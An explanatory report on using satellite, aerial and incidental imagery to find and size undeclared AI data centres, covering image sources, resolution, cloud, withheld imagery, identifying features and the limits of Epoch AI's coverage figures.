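# Verifying undeclared AI compute with incidental and satellite imagery

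## What is being verified, and with what

An AI data centre is one or more buildings that house chips made for training and running AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the largest ones, counts several buildings as one data centre when they are close together (roughly, less than 10 km apart), have the same hardware owner or operator, and run specialised hardware such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Large data centres draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and gigawatt sites are now appearing. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, so the site needs cooling machinery. It usually also needs a substation and rows of backup generators. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, where a satellite, an aircraft or a passer-by with a phone can photograph it.

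Many plans for checking who has how much AI hardware include imagery. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use "verification" for any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is keeping to agreed rules, usually by catching breaches. The party checking may want to know whether an owner's declaration about a site is true, or may suspect that a site exists that nobody has declared.

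### Who wants to know

The literature mainly discusses using satellite imagery to check on states, though this is not yet its main use in practice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their enforcement, six of which include satellite surveillance as a way to find hidden capacity. One of the more demanding proposals, a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), would start monitoring at 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the field uses as a standard measure of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, which is over 600 times that threshold.

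As of late November 2026, no agreement that obliges states to declare their AI compute has come to light, so "undeclared", applied to states, refers for now to a duty that exists only in proposals. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, and neither passage mentions computing capacity. The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Under that accord, the San Francisco Declaration, the signatories work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology; VOA's account of it includes no duty to report chips. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump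 announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that no details followed.

Export-control authorities have a more immediate interest. In a November 2026 statement, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presented a new rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS (2026) is the official text). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked sites. That measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100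 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which would need about one megawatt. The rule depends on who rents the chips, which pictures can't show. Pictures could be more useful in Malaysia, where the trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An analyst could compare the disclosed power use with the equipment outside.

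Local regulators and residents care about other things. In Memphis, the dispute was over gas turbines at Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra ones.

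Finally, researchers want a map of the industry, and the best public one, Epoch AI's database, has large gaps. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Being missing from the database does not make a site undeclared in the sense used here, because its owner may never have had to report it to anyone.

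### Four questions about a site

People often conflate four questions that need different evidence: whether a facility exists, whether it is an AI data centre, how much AI compute it holds, and whether it is running.

Satellite imagery can show that something is being built without showing what it is. An image from 3 May 2024 of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. The developer, Khazna, didn't announce a 100 MW data centre there until October. Even a finished data centre can look like a warehouse from above. FAS suggests looking at the edges of the building, where a warehouse has loading areas and trucks and a data centre has power and cooling equipment. A building that is clearly a data centre may still be full of ordinary servers.

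The question of size needs some units. AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised AI chips at a site, leaving out all other computing there. Analysts express it in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would give the same peak performance. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that all the chips could perform and divides by the figure for one H100:

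H100e = peak operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Analysts can't read a facility's compute directly from images, but they can use the cooling equipment to estimate its IT power. This is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information, so a 120 MW Google facility would have about 100 MW of IT power. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly equate 10,000 H100e with 10 MW. This conversion fits the H100, but a newer chip that does more work per watt provides more H100e for the same 10 MW. An analyst who guesses the chip wrongly will therefore get the compute wrong even with a perfect power estimate.

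H100e and IT power both measure capacity. A hall of idle chips has the same H100e as a busy one, so whether the chips are running is a separate question. Ordinary photographs reveal little more once construction ends. FAS mentions parked vehicles, which show that staff are probably present, and notes that a still image cannot show how fast a cooling fan is spinning. What the chips are computing is another separate question. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as different violations, and images provide evidence almost entirely about the data centres.

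### Where undeclared compute could be

Undeclared compute means AI chips that a party was obliged to report but did not. They could be at a new site unknown to outsiders, in an existing building with some other use, or inside a declared data centre alongside the reported chips.

Images are most likely to reveal undeclared compute at a new site, because the builders have to clear land, lay foundations and put up a hall. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the industry figure that FAS uses. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a less conventional location for "dark compute", the seabed, but says it is unclear whether training frontier models there is feasible.

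Chips installed in an existing building leave fewer traces, since the only visible changes may be extra cooling units and a larger power connection. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that at 1,000 H100e, the cooling units are of a type also used by hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100e, everything fits into a 12-metre container.

Extra chips inside a declared site are even harder to detect, because every visible feature already has an innocent explanation. Suppose a party declares 80,000 H100e in a hall with power and cooling for 100,000. It could install the other 20,000 without changing anything outdoors. Imagery would help only if the extra chips required new outdoor equipment, or if the declared figure looked too small for the cooling plant. In the second case, the party can always say that the spare capacity is for later.

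Because of difficulties like these, Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for sites should be the main effort. They would track chips from the factory onward, because covert data centres may be hard to detect, developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Their argument is strong for chips that have yet to be made, but weaker for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Somebody would still have to search for those chips, at least when an agreement starts.

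### Incidental pictures, tasked pictures and visits

Incidental imagery consists of pictures taken for purposes other than the search, such as routine satellite archives, mapping flights, press photographs and pictures posted by passers-by. Tasked imagery consists of satellite or aerial pictures ordered for a specific place and time. Epoch AI uses both, and buys archived and new pictures through the same broker.

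Whether a picture counts as tasked or incidental depends on how it is used. One of the Memphis photographs came from a flight on 31 March 2025 by the group SouthWings for the Southern Environmental Law Center. It was a tasked picture for the people counting turbines. FAS later reprinted it to teach readers what turbines and backup generators look like, and for that purpose it was incidental. Many pictures in commercial archives probably have a similar history, since a customer first ordered them for reasons that the next buyer never learns.

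Tasked imagery differs from incidental imagery in price and waiting time, and it also requires a cue, meaning information from any source that tells an analyst where to look. Incidental imagery can supply that cue. For example, Epoch AI was looking on Google Earth for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, when it found Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about. The drawback of incidental imagery is that the analyst cannot choose the date, angle or resolution.

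A targeted inspection is a visit by inspectors to a named site, whether routine or on suspicion. Inspectors can do things that overhead cameras can't, such as counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that they stay. Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whether they need the other state's permission. Inspections do, but a state can use national technical means, which are its own satellites and other remote sensors, without the other party's help. Nuclear verification already combines the two, as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan its inspections.

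### What each kind of image records

An optical satellite measures sunlight reflected from the ground in visible and near-infrared bands. Its resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 m, enough to show cleared land or a new roof. To identify the features of a data centre, FAS asks for 50 cm or better, and the small fans on air-cooled chillers become distinct only below about 30 cm. WorldView-3, a commercial satellite, reaches 31 cm in black and white and 1.24 m in colour, according to *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (2021), a chapter in a volume on disarmament edited by Malte Göttsche and Alexander Glaser. Optical imaging requires daylight and a view unobstructed by cloud, and it cannot show the chips under a data centre's roof.

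Thermal infrared sensors measure the radiation that surfaces give off because they are warm, so a satellite can use them to map approximate surface temperatures by day or night. FAS lists a data centre's roof and walls, the chillers that blow out waste heat, and the substation as heat signatures that might be visible, and leaves the testing to future work. Thermal images are much coarser than optical ones. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m, and one such pixel covers as much ground as about 136 pixels of a 30 cm optical image. Wasil and colleagues call infrared particularly promising against concealment because the heat of computing hardware is difficult to mask, though their list of evasion techniques includes pumping the heat into a large body of water. A warm roof is evidence that something underneath is using power, but the source could be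 something other than computing, such as a bakery's ovens.

Radar satellites work at night and through most cloud because they send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes. A computer combines echoes from many points along the orbit as though one very long antenna had received them, which is why the technique is called synthetic aperture radar. The image records how strongly each patch of ground reflects microwaves back to the satellite, which depends on its shape, roughness and material. Metal frames and the corners of buildings show up brightly, but the image does not show colour or temperature. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* gives resolutions down to 25 cm for the best commercial radars of 2021, in modes that cover a strip only a few kilometres wide. Radar should suit the monitoring of construction in cloudy regions, but there is little published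 experience of using it on data centres, and FAS again names it as a subject for later research.

### Misses and false alarms

Any search for undeclared compute can go wrong in two ways.

| | Undeclared compute is there | No undeclared compute is there |
|---|---|---|
| The search flags the site | Detection | False alarm |
| The search reports nothing | Miss (false negative) | Correct all-clear |

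Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a method detects. It doesn't account for false alarms, so a method that flagged every building on Earth would have perfect sensitivity and be useless. When real cases are rare, false alarms can far outnumber detections. If ten of 100,000 buildings hold undeclared compute, a method with 90% sensitivity that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would find nine of the ten and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

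Sensitivity also varies with the size of the target. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a satellite-image classifier built by Joshua Clymer in 2025 recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A single average over the whole sample would hide this difference. Four cases are very few, though, and a method that caught half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen.

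Measuring sensitivity requires a list of real sites, but that list can only include sites that someone has already found, and most of their owners made no effort to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore limit their 10,000 H100e figure to facilities that are not deliberately concealed. They cannot rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e would escape detection if a state were trying to hide it.

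## Choosing the images

Analysts usually begin with existing images, which cost little and can show a site as it was before anyone had a reason to watch it. They pay for a new image once a site looks interesting. They have many satellites to choose from. The OECD cites a US Geological Survey count of 472 Earth observation satellites in orbit in 2024, including 270 run by private operators.

### Pictures that already exist

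The free satellite archives cover the most ground. The American Landsat programme has photographed the Earth since 1972. Its two current satellites, Landsat 8 and 9, have a resolution of 30 m and together pass over each place every eight days. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 m and pass over every five days. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a training webinar for community groups, the presenter enters the coordinates of a planned site, a box size of 6 by 6 km and two periods, and a script downloads a picture for each period within minutes. The presenter calls these 10 m pictures "high resolution", but FAS uses that term only for resolutions better than 1 m, so it is safer to compare images by their resolution in metres.

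Planet Labs photographs most of the world's land about once a day with more than two hundred satellites. Its daily PlanetScope images have a resolution of 3 to 5 m, according to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack. Customers normally receive them within hours.

Google Earth is free and often much sharper, because it displays commercial satellite and aerial pictures. But users can't choose the date, and FAS notes that Google Earth doesn't display the exact resolution. Aerial surveys are sharper still. Epoch AI used a picture from the survey company Vexcel to count 24 fans on each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Survey aircraft need permission to fly, however, so they are unlikely to provide pictures of a state that is hiding something.

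Photographs taken from the ground show features that a roof hides from above, such as wall vents, loading doors and company signs. Mapping cars take some of these, but only from public roads and often years apart. Builders, journalists and residents take others, and drones can photograph what a fence hides. Epoch AI uses drone video and thermal images to identify equipment and help work out when a site starts running. A photograph posted without a location is of little use until someone matches its buildings or terrain to an overhead image.

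### What an order buys

An analyst who tasks a satellite can choose the date, angle and resolution of the picture. The date could be the week after an owner says a building is finished. A nearly vertical view is best for counting units on a roof, while a slanted one shows walls and exhaust stacks. The sharpest widely sold satellite pictures have a resolution of about 30 cm, but the OECD mentions a commercial 10 cm sensor that reached orbit in March 2025.

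According to FAS, commercial imagery costs roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Providers release old images more readily than new ones.

At those prices, a buyer needs to know the location before ordering images. At the lowest rate, a 5 by 5 km square around a known address costs $375, while photographing a 100 by 100 km region once costs $150,000. WorldView-3 photographs a strip 13.1 km wide (Göttsche and Glaser, *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, Federal Foreign Office, 2021), so the region would take eight strips. At 30 cm resolution, it would also fill about 110 billion pixels, compared with 100 million at Sentinel-2's 10 m, and a person or program would have to look through them.

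The table compares the main image sources. Revisit times assume a clear sky, and the delays are typical when no government or provider is withholding images.

| Source | Resolution | How often | Price | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 30 m | Every 8 days | Free | Hours to days |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Every 5 days | Free | About a day |
| Sentinel-1 (radar) | About 20 m | Every 6 to 12 days | Free | About a day |
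| PlanetScope | 3–5 m | About daily | By subscription | Hours |
| Google Earth | Varies, often below 1 m | Irregular | Free | Months to years |
| Aerial surveys | Roughly 5–20 cm | Irregular, often yearly or less | By quotation | Weeks to months |
| Street-level mapping | Fine detail from the road | Irregular, often years apart | Free to view | Months to years |
| Photographs by builders, press and residents | Varies | By chance | Mostly free | Minutes to years |
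| Archived fine satellite images | About 30–50 cm | Depends on earlier orders | From about $15 per sq km | Short |
| Tasked optical satellite | About 30 cm | On request | Hundreds to thousands of dollars an image | Depends on the queue and cloud |
| Tasked radar satellite | Down to about 25 cm | On request | By quotation | Depends on the queue |
| Commissioned flight or drone | A few centimetres | On request | By quotation | Depends on permission and weather |

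The cheapest sources in the table provide frequent images at low resolution, while the sharpest images are taken rarely or only when someone pays for them. Free imagery may also change. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether commercial providers could take it over.

### What resolution means for a hall and a fan

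A data hall might be 200 m long and 100 m wide, with cooling tower fans 5.5 m across, the size Epoch AI identified at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Dividing each dimension by the image's resolution gives its size in pixels.

| Resolution | Hall, in pixels | Fan, in pixels across |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | About 7 × 3 | 0.2 |
| 10 m | 20 × 10 | 0.55 |
| 4 m | 50 × 25 | 1.4 |
| 50 cm | 400 × 200 | 11 |
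| 30 cm | 667 × 333 | 18 |

At 10 m resolution, the hall is a clear rectangle of 200 pixels, but the fan has no visible shape. The fan covers about 24 square metres and a pixel covers 100, so even a fan that falls wholly inside one pixel supplies only about a quarter of that pixel's light. The analyst sees one slightly darker or lighter square, which could equally be a skylight or a parked lorry. Daily images at 4 m don't help much, because the fan is still only one or two pixels wide. At 30 cm, the fan is a disc about 18 pixels wide, and the analyst can count and measure the fans.

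Cooling towers are easier to make out than the fans on air-cooled chillers, which may be only about a metre wide. A fan that size is three pixels across at 30 cm per pixel and two at 50 cm. An image good enough to identify a building as a data centre may therefore still be too coarse for estimating its power.

Free images show construction well. Khazna announced that its data centre in Ajman would have a footprint of 100,000 square metres, which is 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels. In a Sentinel-2 image of 14 October 2024, the day before the announcement, FAS could make out the outline of the site and a dark line across the disturbed ground. FAS could identify the line as the beginning of a paved road only in a sharper Google Earth image from a month later.

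### Cloud

Suppose that each pass of an optical satellite has a 30% chance of a clear view, regardless of the pass before. The chance that six passes all fail is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118

or about 12%. Six Sentinel-2 passes take about a month, so roughly one month in eight would produce no usable picture.

The true chance that every pass fails is usually higher, because cloudy days come in runs. If 55% of passes are clear in the dry half of the year and 5% in the wet half, the average is still 30%. But the chance that six passes all fail is 0.8% in the dry season (0.45⁶) and 73.5% in the wet season (0.95⁶), which averages about 37% over the year, three times the simple estimate. Shorter cloudy spells also matter, particularly for daily satellites, because six daily passes fall within one week and a single weather system can cloud over all of them.

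The Center for Progressive Reform's script can blend several partly cloudy images into one clear picture. But the result no longer shows a single date, so a roof built halfway through the period may appear faintly or not at all.

For new buildings, cloud mostly delays detection. In the imaginary place above, Sentinel-2 has a 16% chance of getting no clear view in the wet half-year, but a hall built in those months will still be standing when the sky clears. Cloud can permanently hide brief stages of construction, though. For example, FAS suggests that open foundations may reveal how the owner plans to arrange the racks of computers, and nobody can photograph the foundations once the roof is on.

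Radar can fill in many of the missing dates. During the 2026 war in Iran, the investigative group Bellingcat used a tool based on free Sentinel-1 radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf, as Columbia Journalism Review describes. A similar before-and-after comparison should be able to detect a large steel frame going up under cloud. Commercial radars give far more detail, and the OECD mentions a 2023 image with a resolution of 16 cm. But a radar image is harder to read than a photograph with the same pixel size, because bright echoes can hide the outline of metal equipment. For an undeclared data centre, radar is probably most useful as a cue. If it shows that something large has appeared, the analyst can order an optical image for the next clear day.

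### Gaps, old maps and blurred areas

A search can miss a site because no suitable image of it is available. Archives of high-resolution imagery are especially uneven because satellites mostly collect it where customers have requested it. A builder who wanted privacy might choose a remote plot, which may have very few high-resolution images if no customer has asked for them.

Ajman had better coverage than most places, but its record still has long gaps. FAS's case study has no Google Earth images between 3 May and 16 November 2024 (197 days), or between then and 3 April 2025 (138 days). Construction began in the first gap and was visible in the free Sentinel-2 image.

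Public maps can also be badly out of date. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a Google Earth picture of the Colossus site with the substations marked. The picture was from April 2023, almost 15 months earlier, and one label marked a "future" 150 MW substation. Without the labels, the picture would have shown no sign of that substation. An old image is more dangerous than a missing one, because someone who doesn't check the date may take it as evidence that nothing has been built.

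Map services also blur some sensitive places. A blurred patch is a sign that there is something to look at, and another supplier may have a clear image of the same ground. Recording the blurred patch as searched would be a mistake.

### Withheld and delayed images

The clearest recent case of withholding began in March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 6 March Planet imposed a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. It soon lengthened the hold to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that on 4 April the company said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. The policy applied to images taken from 9 March onward. Planet would still release some images case by case and expected the policy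 to last until the conflict ended, according to AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026).

Vantor, the other large American provider, also restricted access, although it said that Washington had not explicitly asked it to. Its controls can limit who may order new images or buy old ones, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*, so both tasked and incidental imagery can become unavailable at once. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Vantor also has a standing policy against giving news outlets images of American, NATO and allied forces. That policy might well cover a data centre inside an allied military base.

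SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery, but restrictions continued in the industry. On 6 October the reseller Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* told customers that for six months there had been zones, including some in Europe and North America, for which the company could not deliver high-resolution images. The zones had shrunk considerably in the preceding weeks but had not disappeared.

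How much a delay matters depends on what the analyst is looking for. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, says in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that a two-week delay makes it harder to establish facts while events are still developing. The same delay hardly matters for a building that takes 18 months to put up. The indefinite hold was more serious, because 9 March to early July is almost four months, about a fifth of such a build. The zone included the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna planned to finish the first phase of its Ajman site in December 2026.

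Researchers found substitutes, including Sentinel images and pictures from the French company Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image. The Washington Post used satellite pictures that Iran had released of damage to American bases, after checking them against older Planet images and coarser European ones. The pictures appeared genuine, but the reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures in the older Planet images that Iran's release did not show. An inspectorate should likewise expect that a set of pictures from an interested party may be incomplete even if each one is authentic.

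The US government has considerable power over this market. Licences for American imaging companies include a "shutter control" provision, which lets the government order them to withhold pictures for national security. Columbia Journalism Review points out that the government has never formally used the provision, but it has limited access in other ways. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite able to photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified imagery that it had bought from commercial providers. A state with its own satellites could keep collecting images during such an interruption, but an international inspectorate that bought only from American companies could lose its view of a suspected site if Washington asked them to withhold images. The inspectorate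 would need contracts with suppliers in several countries, signed before any dispute began.

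## Finding and recognising a site nobody has announced

Even the best image archive is of little use to an analyst who doesn't know where to look. Epoch AI usually starts with a cue to a data centre's location, searches the area by eye, and compares what it finds with data centres it already knows. It seldom discovers one by scanning the landscape.

### From a cue to a building

The cues come from company announcements, news reports, social media, other organisations' databases and Epoch AI's own older list of GPU clusters. That list already included OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, while Epoch AI learned of the Goodnight data centre from the data firm Aterio. Some cues include an address, but others name only a city or county, so an analyst may have to search Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images of the whole area.

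The New York Times had alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, and Epoch's analysts read that some of them were in Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres. On Google Earth they saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and when they zoomed in, they found buildings that could have been data centres. They compared these with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana, and the designs matched.

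The analysts relied heavily on press reports, which identified the county to search and named Amazon, so they knew which design to look for. Without the name, they would have found only large new buildings on cleared land, which are common in the United States. The clearing would also have been less conspicuous a few years later, after grass had grown back.

Matching works because large companies reuse their designs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) relies on this reuse to check lists of hyperscale data centres, the very large ones run by companies such as Google and Amazon. The researchers checked overhead images to see whether each listed address fell on a building that could plausibly be a data centre. They warn that an address may belong to another building on the campus, and that both the lists and the images may be out of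 date. An analyst therefore also has to check the area around each listed address.

The clearest incidental discovery in Epoch AI's account was in New Albany, where the analysts noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's. They had no cue for either company's sites, but the cue for Meta's had brought them to a place with an unusual number of data centres. Google also has a campus there, directly across the street from Meta's, according to *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter article on the largest AI campuses. New sites tend to cluster near major power lines and fibre networks, so it makes sense to look around every known site for others. The New Albany discovery is much weaker evidence about the chance that someone would notice a single data centre in empty country.

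If the search by eye fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for documents that might give a more precise address, such as building permits and the air-quality permits that diesel generators normally require. This works well in the United States, where many local governments put permits online. It would be much less useful against a government that was hiding a data centre, since that government would also control the permits.

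### Features that identify a data centre

When no company design is available for comparison, analysts have to rely on features that most AI data centres share. Epoch AI uses three.

The first is cooling equipment outside the building, usually on the roof or on the ground around the hall. From above, it appears as rectangular units with fans on top, and the fans sometimes look like dark holes.

Backup generators are the second feature. They are rectangular too, but they stand in a row along the side of the building and may have exhaust stacks. FAS adds that they have no visible fans, which distinguishes them from the cooling units.

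The third is a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with metal boxes and cables on top. FAS distinguishes it from a switchyard, which routes power without changing the voltage and so generally has no transformers.

These features are unusual in combination, though each is common on its own. A hospital has backup generators, a cold store has rooftop cooling units, and a steelworks has a substation. Suppose, for illustration, that one large building in twenty has each feature. If the features occurred independently, one building in 8,000 would have all three (20 × 20 × 20). The real share would be higher, because a factory that uses a lot of power often needs a lot of cooling as well. Even so, finding all three gives an analyst much better evidence than finding a large hall with fans.

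The features are also stronger evidence together than alone. FAS identifies the main building of xAI's Colossus partly by its size and flat white roof, but says that such a hall might not be immediately identifiable on its own. The equipment around it confirms that it is a data centre.

### Designs that lack the usual features

Some data centres don't show all three features. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as companies pack more power into each hall, but for now a rule that required visible fans would miss some of the world's largest AI sites. Analysts could still recognise the Amazon buildings in Madison County because they had seen others like them and because the site has rows of backup generators. If a state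 designed its own fanless hall, analysts would have no earlier examples to compare it with.

Substations can be indoors. Epoch AI says that in China a rectangular building often covers them, although the cables coming out are still visible. FAS expects the same in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where a building helps control the temperature, and mentions noise reduction as another reason. Near Khazna's site in Ajman, the local utility keeps its power station in a white-roofed rectangular building, which could be mistaken for a small data hall in a coarse image.

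An analyst can also count too many features, for example by assuming that a substation next to a large hall belongs to it when it serves other customers. At Colossus, one of the three nearby substations was there before xAI arrived and supplied the site with only 8 MW.

Some companies have recently changed how they build and power their sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI describing Prometheus as a mixture of weatherproof tents, rented data centre space and Meta's traditional buildings. Epoch AI had to combine land-use maps, gas turbine permits and pictures of the cooling equipment to identify and measure it. xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start powering Colossus 2, so a picture of the Memphis hall alone might not include them. A company that generates its own power to open sooner may not need a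 substation at first, although Epoch AI says that nearly every site eventually gets a grid connection.

The generators are also becoming less informative. Companies often install enough of them to power the whole site during an outage, but Epoch AI says that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. A very large site could therefore have a short row of generators.

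Because of these exceptions, an analyst who required all three features would miss sites like Amazon's. Accepting any two would catch more of those sites but also flag more factories by mistake. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many AI data centres show all three features, or how many other buildings do.

### Buildings that look similar

Warehouses are the most common data centre look-alikes. At 10 m resolution, the trucks and loading areas that distinguish them are not visible, and a warehouse looks like any other pale, rectangular building. Factories are harder to tell apart from data centres because some have both heavy power connections and cooling equipment.

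Cryptocurrency mines are even harder to distinguish from AI data centres, because they are also halls full of specialised chips that draw a great deal of power. In December 2025 SatVu (2025) published a 3.5 m thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and pointed out its cooling systems, substations and other high-load equipment. SatVu calls the site a data centre. Backup generators might help to tell the two apart, because a miner can usually tolerate stopping during a power cut, but a lack of generators is only weak evidence of a mine now that some AI sites are cutting back on them.

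An ordinary data centre has the same kinds of equipment as an AI data centre. The amount of cooling relative to floor area is a clue, because AI chips concentrate more heat in less space, but one campus can contain both kinds of data centre. *Data Centers 2026* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than 1 GW of computing capacity, of which about 500 MW is for AI. An image can't show which part is for AI. Epoch AI mostly limits its database to data centres that began operating in 2024 or later, to focus on those built for AI. Relying partly on a building's date to judge what is inside is sensible for mapping an industry, but the date would be poor evidence in a dispute about whether a state had broken an agreement.

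Nuclear verification has also had cases of mistaken identity, and *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) discusses three. A cylindrical concrete foundation in Iran looked like part of a reactor under construction, but it was for a hotel. A suspected centrifuge plant for enriching uranium in Syria was a cotton textile plant. A "mystery complex" in China was a group of commercial factories.

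The hotel shows the danger of relying on a single striking feature. Reactors often have round foundations, but so do some other buildings, and at that stage there was little else to look at. Later images would show a hotel taking shape. The textile plant is more like the problem with data centres. The activity that mattered would have taken place under an ordinary industrial roof, so more pictures of the roof might not have settled the question.

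### What the coverage figures measure

Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. Its database launched in November 2025 with 13 large sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their capacity at about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15% of the 15 million that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 6 November was 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. In late November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power.

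Analysts may never have examined images of the other 55%, so that figure isn't the miss rate of satellite imagery. Imagine 200 data centres of equal size. Analysts receive cues about 100 of them, examine the images and recognise 90. Their coverage is 45%, but they missed only 10% of the sites they examined. Calculating the miss rate of imagery would require knowing how many real data centres Epoch AI's analysts looked at and failed to recognise. Epoch AI doesn't publish that number and probably couldn't know it.

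Epoch AI also prioritises large sites. The original 13 sites each accounted for a little over one percentage point of world compute, while the next 73 each added about 0.4 points, though the comparison is rough because the world total was also growing. The database largely excludes sites that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount of power. Some of the missing compute is therefore at sites that Epoch AI has chosen not to cover or hasn't reached yet. If a site was absent in November 2025 and added in August 2026, that doesn't mean an analyst had looked at it earlier and made a mistake.

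The world total is also uncertain. It comes from Epoch AI's database of chip sales, which relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An error in the total would make the coverage figure wrong even if Epoch AI had measured every site in its database perfectly. Given the published interval, the uncovered share could be anywhere from 22% to 70%.

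The true miss rate for undeclared sites could also be much higher than 55%, since few owners of the known sites tried to hide them. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres will be so obscure that no news, rumour or database mentions them. The owner of an undeclared site would keep it obscure on purpose, so a method that starts with news and databases would be least likely to find the sites that matter most to an inspectorate.

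### Searching without a cue

Researchers disagree about whether analysts could find such sites from images alone. FAS says that satellite imagery is not well suited to identifying data centres from scratch, and that even hyperscale buildings may be too generic to recognise if the analyst doesn't already know the location. Epoch AI is more optimistic about large sites because massive chillers are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, estimating that satellites can reliably find unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100e or more.

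Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between seeing a site and distinguishing it from other large buildings. A gigawatt data centre will be visible in almost any satellite image of the area, but FAS is concerned that thousands of other large buildings will be visible too.

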